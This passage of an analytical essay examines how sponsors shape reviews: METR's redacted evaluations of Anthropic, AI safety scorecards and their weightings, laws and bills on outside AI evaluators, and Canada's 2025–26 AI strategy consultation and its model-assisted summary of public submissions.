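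The companies could also exit silently, for any reason, until they had approved the use of their non-public information. They gave that approval after METR had written each of them a private report and before it wrote the public one. A company could apparently read METR's private assessment and then leave without anyone outside knowing that it had taken part.

The result is a milder version of the problem with unpublished drug trials. Suppose half of all AI companies join such an exercise, and 30% of those that join dislike their private draft and drop out. Of every 100 companies, 50 never took part, 15 left and 35 appear in the published report. A reader should then think there is a 23% chance (15 out of 65) that any company missing from the report left because it disliked its draft. If exits were public, readers would know which 15 had left and would have no reason to suspect the other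 50.

Letting companies leave a review secretly can be unfair to those that did nothing wrong. METR's website lists Amazon among five companies with which it has piloted assessments of this general kind, but only the other four are in the May report. Amazon most likely worked with METR on something else rather than withdrawing. As long as exits are secret, though, METR cannot clear an absent company without revealing which companies did leave.

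METR acknowledged that it accepted these terms because its work depends on good relationships with companies. It offered silent exit partly for that reason. Those relationships also affected smaller decisions. METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment.

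METR describes leaving out weak and irrelevant claims that were unflattering to the companies, and ties this to its relationships with them. Cutting such claims is good editing, but if METR was readier to keep flattering claims that were just as weak, the report as a whole was more favorable to the companies than the evidence warranted, even though every sentence in it was true. The report also gave readers little help in comparing the four companies, although a customer or regulator might have wanted to know which was the most careful.

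Still, the pilot got four rivals to show an outsider their best unreleased models, and METR calls it a meaningful improvement that the companies had no right of approval. If METR had insisted that any withdrawal be made public, it might have been left with one company or none. METR stood by its conclusions, but it acknowledged that the pilot was not designed for robust accountability and wanted clearer disclosure rules for future assessments.

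### What Anthropic took out in November

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. On 15 October the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to do this with a team from METR, which would publish the results of its risk assessments. It said that it could not make all its safety information public, because some would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see the unpublished information and "share evidence and reasoned conclusions". Anthropic also wanted evaluators to be independent, which ruled out people who owned shares in the company they were evaluating.

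For another METR review that October, Anthropic held a veto but made no redactions. A reviewer who knows about a veto may still soften the report before anyone objects.

The next assessment was a much harder test of the arrangement. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out whether the company was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speed-up was due to AI itself. They saw test scores for unreleased models, internal measures of training and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this was more than METR had expected, and that METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions. But Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR's staff could not freely browse Anthropic's systems and that the company refused some of their requests for data.

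Midway through the work, Anthropic also narrowed the scope by dropping METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny notes that METR had not yet reached a conclusion on the subject, so the company was not burying a finding, but it did prevent METR from reaching one. Outsiders would very much like to know how much computing power a company devotes to safety.

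In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. METR says in a notice at the top of the report that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

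METR could publish that notice because, under the approach to transparency it had set out in October, it had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks.

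Readers could tell that evidence was missing, but not what it showed. The most precise evidence left in public was a combined score on many tests, which had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times its earlier rate. Under other reasonable methods of analysis, the figure could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. The informal Slack polls that also remained public were much less precise. Anthropic's staff voted with emoji and said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave the polls little weight, and Brinsa points out that feeling faster at work is different from building better models faster.

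Much of what METR saw in private also had several plausible interpretations, and the team did not agree unanimously on the headline figure. Other experts with the same material might well have reached a different number. The redactions are therefore a more serious problem than if they had hidden a single clear measurement, because readers had to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

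Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason does reasonably well on the test of whether the company would have withheld the same material from a favourable report, because a training trick would help a rival whatever the report concluded. There is also a safety argument for the redactions, since a company worried about the pace of AI would not want to speed up other developers.

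But a reason like this can justify removing a great deal, because almost any number that shows how fast a company is moving, and why, could help a competitor. The more closely a review deals with the causes of progress, the more of it the company can remove. Anthropic had offered evaluators' published evidence as a substitute for material it could not release itself, but three weeks later the public got mainly the conclusions on the question that mattered most to this assessment.

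### The early-warning threshold

It isn't obvious which answer Anthropic wanted from the November assessment. The finding that the pace had doubled supported Amodei's argument that the industry should slow down. Chan and Huamani also report that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast. That finding is therefore poor evidence of METR's independence.

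A second METR review, published the same day, is better evidence. It covered Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, in which the company discussed how close its models had come to an early-warning threshold for automated research. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version, where the company was less sure. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, though exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

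In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". A few days later Cotra went further, saying that on her reading of Anthropic's safety policy, the company had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

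METR could make this criticism only because it had both versions. Someone with only the public text would have had no reason to doubt "not yet by a factor of 2", which was literally compatible with an estimate of 1.97. Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing an account that made its public wording look selective, since it had the right to redact non-public information from this review as well.

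### Whether a chosen evaluator can say no

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the AI blogger SE Gyges argues that none of this amounts to oversight, because METR is too close to Anthropic, too small, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside.

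An example came up in the November assessment, after Gyges wrote. One member of METR's team had talked to Anthropic about a job and declined an offer. Bot Mutiny reports that METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review the person's work. That is a sensible way to handle one case, but the same few organisations employ most of the people who understand these models, so the next team may well have a similar problem.

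The November figures fit Gyges's complaint about size, which was written before they were available. The review had the equivalent of two and a half people for eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work, to assess research at one of the world's leading AI companies. By comparison, the *Columbia* board had more than 120 staff.

METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are the best answer to the charge that METR was captive. An organisation protecting its access at all costs would not have told the public that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, that the company's survey had a counting error, or that the company had probably chosen the less informative way to describe its own speed. These criticisms were close to the main question, unlike complaints about a training schedule. METR also seems to have accepted evidence that contradicted its expectations. Mowshowitz, a commentator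 who had long thought that progress was speeding up, remarked that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration before it found one.

In March, May and November 2026, METR examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe was low, and each time it agreed. The claim may well have been right each time. The models were in wide use without disaster, and nothing suggests that METR withheld a more pessimistic view. But there is no recorded case of METR publicly saying that a model was too dangerous to use, so it is impossible to tell from the record whether that conclusion would have survived the redactions, or whether Anthropic would have invited METR back.

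That last pressure differs from the one on the auditors in Gujarat, who depended on the plants for their fees. METR's donors would presumably welcome a tough report. But only the companies can grant access, and without it METR has far less to report on. METR acknowledged in November that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. By October Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face. Having more evaluators could increase scrutiny, but it could also make it easier for a company to choose a lenient one.

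A company would face some public scrutiny if it dropped an evaluator that had criticised it. METR, for example, could say publicly that its access had ended, and journalists would ask why. That protection is strongest when the evaluator is well known and the agreement is public, and it disappears if the company has a right to end the agreement silently. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepted the redactions as a condition of getting a report at all. He still wanted Congress to see the full version, and suggested that it subpoena the company.

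## Reviews of AI companies that do not need their consent

Anyone who reviews an AI company uninvited can choose the question, the reviewers and the deadline, and can publish everything, though the company usually decides what they see. Congress could subpoena the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's November report, but most outsiders have no such power.

### Marking the companies' promises

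At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out how a company will look for catastrophic risks from its models and what it will do if it finds them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit, scored the twelve frameworks published by then. They needed nobody's permission because they used only these public documents.

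They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each from 0% (no mention) to 100%. Firm promises scored higher than wording such as "we may consider". The criteria covered identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance, meaning who decides and who checks. Each of these four groups was worth a quarter of the total.

Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%. The scores are low partly because the researchers chose a standard that older industries took decades to reach.

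They also published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so a company can point to the line it disputes. And they could compare rivals bluntly, which METR had tried to avoid in its report on four companies. All twelve companies scored 0% on a criterion that bears directly on capture, because none promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

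The researchers could not see what companies do, so a careful company with a vague framework scores badly, and a careless one can score well by promising a lot. For example, xAI had promised to share test results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing them. Companies also earn marks for making a promise, whatever its quality. As Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, a company could earn marks for committing to an outside audit and then pick an auditor who lacks independence, so their method cannot detect a captured audit.

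### How much the weights matter

Equal weights are a choice, even though they sound neutral. The table shows the top five companies' scores recalculated without governance, with their governance scores listed separately.

| Company | Four groups, equal weights | Without governance | Governance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 29% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 20% | 38% |
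| Meta | 21% | 23% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 23% | 11% |

Governance counts for 25% of the total score, and OpenAI would overtake Anthropic if it counted for less than about 19%. Nobody could say that 25% is right and 18% is wrong, so the order of the top two means very little. But no set of weights on the four groups could put any other company first, because each of the others scores below Anthropic on all four or below OpenAI on all four.

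The reviewers were independent of the companies in general, but SaferAI had helped write the framework of one of them, the Emirati company G42, as the researchers disclose. G42 ranks third overall but fifth when governance is excluded. It scored 90% for promising yearly external audits and 90% for its risk committee. SaferAI may just have given good advice, but a company has an advantage when its adviser also writes the mark scheme, and readers can't tell how much of G42's third place this explains.

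The choice of criteria matters more than the weights. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind in Stelling and colleagues' scoring, but another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each scorer counted. They scored only the companies' frameworks, and Meta's contained more explicit commitments. Other scorers also gave credit for safety research and for documents about particular models.

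### A scorer with a cause

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) has a much wider scope. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using public material and a voluntary company survey. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Anthropic's first place hardly depends on the weights, since it led in five of the six domains and OpenAI led only narrowly in the other. The grades themselves depend more on which domains are included. In "existential safety", six of the nine companies got an F and none did better than a D+. Without that domain, Anthropic's average would have risen from a C+ to roughly a B-. Leaving it out will seem absurd to someone who thinks human extinction is the main danger, but someone who doubts the danger will think the domain lowers every company's grade for no good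 reason.

The Future of Life Institute chose the domains, indicators and graders for its index, so it holds most of the powers that a sponsor normally has. It also launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026, and bad grades help its case. This doesn't show that the grades are wrong, since the experts who gave them were volunteers and could have given an A. The index is still evidence from a campaigner, so it makes sense to look at the particular findings before the average.

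Some of those findings would be awkward for a reviewer who needed the companies' goodwill. For example, the institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came near certain danger points. Anyone can check this by comparing the old and new wording.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another safety index in December. It measures how well a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including when users try common tricks to get round a refusal. A model could score very well even if its company has no plan for a catastrophe. All three scorers use the word "safety", so a company can truthfully advertise whichever result suits it, as the ferry company could pick its standard of comparison.

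### What the law already requires

Unlike a scorecard, a law can make a company open its files. Three sets of rules in force or about to take effect deal with outside evaluation of advanced AI.

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A company can show that it meets these duties by signing a code of practice published in July 2025. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test each such model, unless it is similar to one the company has already shown to be acceptably safe or the company looked early and found no suitable evaluator. The second exception could well apply, because few organisations can do the work.

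California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires much less. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. With each new model, it must also state how far outside evaluators were involved, but it need not involve any. Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

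Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep outside audits out of the framework, because a company that never promised an audit does not violate its framework by skipping one. California's legislature had passed a stricter bill in 2024 that would have required yearly audits, but the governor vetoed it.

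New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law and, like that law, does not require an outside audit.

| | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The company, from people who meet the code's standards | Normally the company | The code names the main risks; the company arranges the tests | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary |
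| California, SB 53 | The company, if it uses one | Normally the company | The company | The public gets the company's summary |
| New York, RAISE Act | The company, if it uses one | Normally the company | The company | The public gets the company's account |

In all three, the company still picks and normally pays its own reviewer, as plants in Gujarat did before the trial. Under the EU code, the company at least does not fully control what the reviewer is asked, and the result goes to an official who may act on it.

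The AI Act also gives the European Commission a stronger power. From August 2026 it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. The company chooses neither the reviewer nor the scope. But the Commission may do this only if the information it already has is insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, so most models will probably never be evaluated this way.

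### Auditors by New Year's Eve

The US federal government has so far relied on promises from AI companies. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. Each will also set up an internal safety team and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the end of January.

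The agreement, which grew out of a White House accord in September, is voluntary and leaves all four decisions with the companies. The companies hire the auditors, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The deadline for hiring, which the White House published on 3 December, may make things worse, because a company with four weeks to find an auditor will probably call one it already knows.

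In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a tougher framework that would apply to all developers. As The Decoder describes it, each developer would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it, and a rating and assignment system would prevent "evaluator shopping". However, the developer would presumably still pay its evaluator, whereas the Gujarat reform combined assignment with central payment.

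In November the company's chief executive went further, outlining five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a controlled pace for the most advanced models. Such a law could stop a company from withdrawing an embedded evaluator's access, as Anthropic can now do with METR.

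### Is it regulatory capture?

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture". The phrase normally means that an industry controls its regulator, but here the charge is that a leading company is asking for rules that suit it and burden its rivals. Axios had predicted this kind of accusation in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), when Amodei published his June proposals.

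The suspicion that the plan serves Anthropic's interests has some basis. Anthropic started working with embedded evaluators before any law required it, so it would have less to change than its competitors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Amodei was calling for a slowdown while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He also noted that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX had responded favourably. Their support makes it less likely that the plan is a trick against those two rivals, but a critic of regulatory capture would also expect large companies to agree on rules for their industry.

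The strength of Sacks's charge depends on the provision. If a law required every developer to hire an evaluator of its own choice, it would make Anthropic's present arrangement the standard, and Sacks would have a good case. His case would be weaker if an outside body assigned the evaluators, because Anthropic would lose control over who examines it. A plan can also be right even if it serves a company's interests. The cost to small developers is a separate concern, and exempting them would largely address it.

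### Three bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals from members of Congress, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies use or release them. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would leave the testing to independent verification organisations.

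| Proposal | What the company would give up | Who would gain it |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nothing | Nobody |
| Anthropic's June framework | Part of the choice of evaluator | Whoever runs the assignment system |
| Amodei's November principles | Control of access | Evaluators inside the company |
| MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts | Control of the question | The new regulator, with private organisations doing the tests |
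| SAFE AI Act | Control of the question, the reviewers and access | The government |

Private verifiers have the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's environmental auditors if developers can choose and pay them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, suggests that because there are only about five leading developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

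Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it became law, and models have changed enormously in the past 18 months.

### When the government is the sponsor

A government evaluator is independent of the company but not of the government. The United States already has a small testing centre in the Commerce Department, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, reports that the centre's director was out within days of being hired in April and that the next one resigned after a few months. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

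Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a similar account from the news site The Information, which said three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. Some critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

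There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding. But the White House wants the United States to lead in AI and has told companies to police themselves, so it has an interest in what the tests show. The government can also get early access to models without a law. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 model to trusted partners because the government had asked for time to assess it. If the centre keeps its results private, the public won't learn what the government finds out about the model's abilities.

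Some invented figures illustrate how a reviewer's access and independence trade off. Suppose a company's safety plan has a 50% chance of containing a serious flaw, and three kinds of reviewer might tell the public about it.

| Reviewer | Chance of finding the flaw | Chance of publishing it if found | Chance that the plan is flawed if the public hears nothing bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninvited scorer | 20% | 100% | 44% |
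| Evaluator the company chose | 90% | 50% | 35% |
| Government tester | 80% | 25% | 44% |

The government tester finds four times as many flaws as the scorer, but the public learns no more from its silence than from the scorer's. If the tester had to publish everything it found, the last figure would fall to 17%. A legal duty to publish the main conclusions would therefore inform readers more than extra access would, and the Advisory Committee Act shows that Congress can impose such duties on an agency's outside advisers.

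The table leaves out one advantage of the government tester, its power to act on what it finds. An official who privately discovers a flaw and blocks the model protects people who never hear about it. That works only while officials are willing to act, and outsiders who cannot see the tests cannot tell whether officials are still willing.

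## Government AI strategies: Canada's 30-day task force and two international comparisons

A government that asks for advice on its own AI policy both sponsors the review and owns the plan. Canada took both roles when Evan Solomon, its first minister for AI, announced a task force of experts in September 2025 and opened an online survey in October. The government released the resulting strategy on 4 June 2026.

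In his preface to the Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), Solomon called the strategy "exactly the pragmatic and prudent approach Canadians told us they wanted", so it is fair to ask whether the consultation allowed them to say anything else. The consultation was not a red team in the narrow sense, because nobody asked the task force or the public to attack a plan.

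The previous government's bill to regulate AI, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. In *AI for All, Details to Follow*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) recalls that Solomon began by saying his predecessors had "over-indexed" on regulation.

### Twenty-six questions about how

On 24 September 2025 Solomon promised a new strategy by the end of the year, "almost two years ahead of schedule", according to The Canadian Press' *Ottawa planning 'refreshed' AI strategy, data protection bill* (2025). Two days later he said the strategy would speed up AI and data infrastructure and "drive economy-wide adoption", as quoted in Global Government Forum's *Canada opens consultation on next national AI strategy*. The survey did not open until 1 October.

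Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department in charge, asked for ideas on four themes: faster adoption of safe AI; growing Canadian "champions" and attracting investment; "sovereign" infrastructure under Canadian control; and public trust, skills and safety. ISED's summary of the consultation, *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), reprints the survey's 26 questions. Ten concern AI adoption, commercialisation and scaling up companies, and three concern safety and trust.

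Every question begins with "how", "what", "where" or "which". One is what support would make Canada's champions "own the podium", and another is how government and industry can "accelerate responsible uptake". None is about whether Canada should speed up at all or which uses of AI it should forbid, and none mentions the environment, privacy, copyright or lost jobs. The ferry company similarly asked only how to introduce nine-person crews.

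The wording did not stop people from disagreeing, because they could write whatever they liked in the answer boxes. One question also asked which "frameworks, standards, regulations and norms" Canada needs, so anyone who wanted strict laws could ask for them there. The technology news site BetaKit later searched the answers for keywords and found language about environmental harm in 27% of entries, although no question had raised the subject.

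A question about how to do something affects what a sponsor can report afterwards. If a thousand people answer "don't" when asked about barriers to adoption, an official can truthfully list public distrust as one of the barriers.

### Who sat on the task force

Solomon named the members himself. ISED's *AI Strategy Task Force* lists 28 of them. Sorted by the main job given there, they divide as follows:

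| Background | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and investors | 12 | Cohere, Coveo, Royal Bank of Canada, Inovia Capital |
| Business groups and start-up accelerators | 3 | Council of Canadian Innovators, Build Canada |
| Universities | 8 | Toronto, Alberta, Waterloo (one member is a student) |
| Nonprofits, think tanks and a union | 5 | LawZero, First Nations Technology Council |

Business therefore had 15 of the 28 seats, or 54%. A few people could be counted in more than one row. Ajay Agrawal, for example, is a University of Toronto professor and founded an accelerator whose chief executive also has a seat.

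Solomon had planned for about 20 members and started with 26. Teresa Scassa, who like Geist teaches law at the University of Ottawa, reviewed the first list as soon as it came out. She found few specialists in ethics or social science, nobody with expertise in labour or the environment, and only three people assigned to safety and trust. In *Consultation on Canada's New AI Strategy*, she concluded that the government already had a strategy and wanted recommendations to support it. She called the exercise "a mad rush to a largely predetermined conclusion".

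A large group of Black academics also protested that the task force had no Black members, although biased AI systems are a particular risk to Black Canadians. The government then added a law student, Doyin Adeyemi, to the safety theme. The other late addition was probably Sarah Ryan of the Canadian Union of Public Employees, because Scassa had found no labour expert among the first 26 members. If so, the two additions lowered the business share only from 58% to 54%. The task force still included nobody from a civil liberties or human rights organisation.

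Unlike the members of Team B, the task force's members did not have to agree on a report. The 28 members each wrote at least one of their own, producing 32 in total. A majority could not outvote anyone, so the balance of the membership mattered less than on a panel that votes.

Solomon's panel gave him some advice he had not asked for. BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force* summarises all 348 pages of the panel's reports, which a reporter read without AI. Mary Wells, an engineering dean, wanted "red lines" for uses of AI that are too dangerous, and an independent regulator or commissioner to monitor the government's own use. Adeyemi proposed "no go areas" modelled on European law. Dan Debow of Build Canada wanted light rules and warned the government not to revive the old bill.

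It could not show him what an absent expert would have written. No member came from an environmental group, for example, to ask whether the new data centres justified the electricity and water they would use. Members were also to "consult their networks", which Scassa thought sounded like insider networking. Conversations between private citizens and their contacts would probably leave no records that an outsider could request.

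### A sprint for the public only

The government called the consultation a "national sprint" and kept the survey open for 31 days. On 6 November, six days after it closed, a coalition of civil society groups, academics and advocates published an open letter, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject "National Sprint" on AI Strategy* (2025). They asked the government to extend the deadline to 2 February 2026, rebuild the task force and rewrite the survey, whose language they considered leading. They refused to take part until then because they saw the consultation as cover for a "preordained agenda".

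A month is short for a volunteer group that has to read up on a subject, consult its members and write something useful. Scassa made this point in a later article, adding that small businesses and people with full-time jobs have the same difficulty. An AI company with a policy department has staff who can do this work within a month.

Solomon set a short deadline because, he said, Canada could not wait. But the task force's reports, due in November, came out in February, and the strategy appeared 216 days after the survey closed, so only the public had to keep to the original timetable. The extension the coalition requested would still have left the government four months before the strategy appeared. Nobody knew that in October, and Solomon attributed the delay to the need to absorb more than 11,000 submissions. Once he gave up the year-end target, however, the reason for the short deadline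 was gone, and ISED could have reopened the survey.

### Four language models and 64,600 answers

More than 11,300 people and organisations took part, and ISED counted about 64,600 separate answers. It analysed them with a survey tool and a "classification pipeline" built on language models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models sorted the answers into themes, and staff checked the results at several stages. ISED put the success rate at 90% or better. It used the same approach on the task force's reports, and took parts of the published summary directly from the models' output.

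At a 90% success rate, as many as 6,460 answers could be in the wrong category. Most random mistakes would cancel out, but it would matter more if the models tended to misfile one kind of answer, such as by mistaking a flat refusal for a suggestion about how to build trust. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* notes that ISED did not publish its prompts or explain what it counted as a success.

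The larger problem is that the summary has almost no numbers for respondents' opinions. ISED wrote that respondents "strongly emphasized" the need to attract talent and that many were very sceptical of generative AI, but it did not report how many held either view. If 900 people had asked for strict penalties and 100 for tax credits, ISED could have given each group one line.

BetaKit tried to fill this gap with a keyword search of the answers. Its article *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* reports language about economic growth in about 35% of entries and language about ethical harms in 32% or 34.6% (the article gives both figures). Environmental harm appears in 27% and productivity in 21%. These figures are rough, because an answer such as "ethical AI will make Canada rich" would have counted towards both growth and harm. But they suggest that worries about AI were about as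 common as hopes for it, which a reader could not have learned from the summary.

The respondents were also not a representative sample of the country, because they chose to take part. Young people will live with the strategy longest, but only 120 of the 3,146 respondents who gave their age were under 25.

Cohere's role was also awkward. Its model helped to digest the task force's reports, including one by Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, and one by Patrick Pichette, whose firm has invested in Cohere and who urged the government to declare it a national champion. The strategy then gave a page to Cohere and LawZero, a nonprofit whose co-president was also on the task force. There is no sign that the model's output was biased towards Cohere, and Canada has so few developers of this kind that some overlap was hard to avoid. But ISED could easily have used a different model for the task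 force's reports.

### A consensus that the experts did not share

For *An Illusion of Consensus*, Geist asked two AI tools to identify the main themes and disagreements in the task force's 32 reports, then compared the results with the government's summary. He found that ISED had consistently softened the advice. The experts had argued that Canada was good at research and bad at turning it into products, while the summary presented every subject as an equal priority. Some experts thought that grants were doing harm by shielding weak companies from the market. Some wanted to regulate quickly and others feared that broad rules would hurt Canadian firms, but the summary made it look as if everyone agreed on trust and safety.

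Some of the difference between his findings and ISED's may come from the instructions, because he asked his tools for disagreements and ISED set out to find common themes. He also overstated his case in places. He wrote that the summary did not engage with government purchasing as an alternative to grants or admit that slow procurement was a problem, but ISED reported a "broad consensus" that procurement needed modernising and mentioned "risk-averse purchasing". The summary did leave out the claim that grants were counterproductive.

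His main finding holds up, because people who read the reports themselves reached it too. BetaKit's reporter found the diagnosis remarkably consistent but the remedies varied and sometimes conflicting. Jaxson Khan, a former adviser to ISED, said much the same after reading some of them. On safety, for example, ISED's summary of the experts' views mentions dashboards, trust labels, audits and tiered risk assessments, but omits Wells's red lines, Adeyemi's no-go areas and Debow's warning against new rules, so an official who read only the summary would not have known there was a choice to make.

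In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, Scassa noticed a similar change within the summary of the public's answers. In the body, respondents repeatedly call for meaningful regulation, penalties and strict liability. In the conclusion, ISED reports a "general consensus" on certification standards, independent audits and AI literacy, most of which don't require legislation. She called this a "rather convenient consensus" around where the government was probably heading. She missed that the conclusion does mention "strict liability laws" in a sentence on security. The strategy itself does not mention liability, according to *CIPPIC's Initial Analysis of Canada's AI Strategy*, by an internet law clinic at the University of Ottawa.

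### What the government did well

ISED called this the largest public consultation in its history. It published all 32 expert reports, named the four models, described its method and consulted outside researchers about it. It also warned readers that its conclusions were summaries, not a detailed account. Few sponsors in the earlier cases disclosed as much.

The government also released the survey answers, although Geist implied otherwise when he wrote that "unlike the public survey responses" the experts' reports were online. The open-data record (ISED, 2026) dates their publication to 2 February 2026, the same week as his article. The summary directs readers to the data, Scassa mentions it, and BetaKit could not have run its keyword search without it. Geist had probably not found the file.

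Scassa acknowledged that this openness made the criticism possible. Nobody had to file a request and wait months for the documents. ISED controlled the summary, but it also released the evidence, so anyone who doubted the summary could check it. The government still kept more control than the release suggests, because most people will never open a file of 64,600 answers.

Carole Piovesan, a lawyer who took part in an earlier consultation, told BetaKit that such reports are meant to give only "a flavour" of the discussion. Another defence is that an elected government can choose to pursue faster adoption and reasonably ask people how to achieve it, and voters can judge that choice later. This is a good defence of the questions, but it does not support Solomon's statement that Canadians had told the government they wanted this approach.

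### What changed by June

The table compares what the government announced at the start with what it heard and what it did.

| Subject | In the launch themes? | Task force | Public's answers | Strategy of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster adoption | Yes | Broad support | Support, with many warnings against haste | Raise business use from 12% to 60% by 2034 |
| Canadian champions | Yes | Support, but disputes over grants | Support for Canadian ownership, fear of a bubble | $500 million fund that can take stakes in companies |
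| Sovereign infrastructure | Yes | Broad support | Support, with environmental conditions | Public supercomputer and large data centres |
| Binding rules for AI | No | Split | Calls for strict regulation and penalties | Privacy and online safety bills, but no AI law |
| Creators' rights | No | Little | Consent and payment for use of their work | $50 million to help creators use AI |
| International alliances | No | Proposed by LawZero's co-president | Little | One of six pillars |

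The first three rows are weak evidence that the government had already made up its mind. The experts and much of the public also wanted Canadian infrastructure and Canadian companies, so an open-minded government could have reached the same conclusions. The fourth row is better evidence. Solomon had said before the consultation that he wanted less emphasis on regulation, many respondents asked for more, and the strategy contains no law specific to AI.

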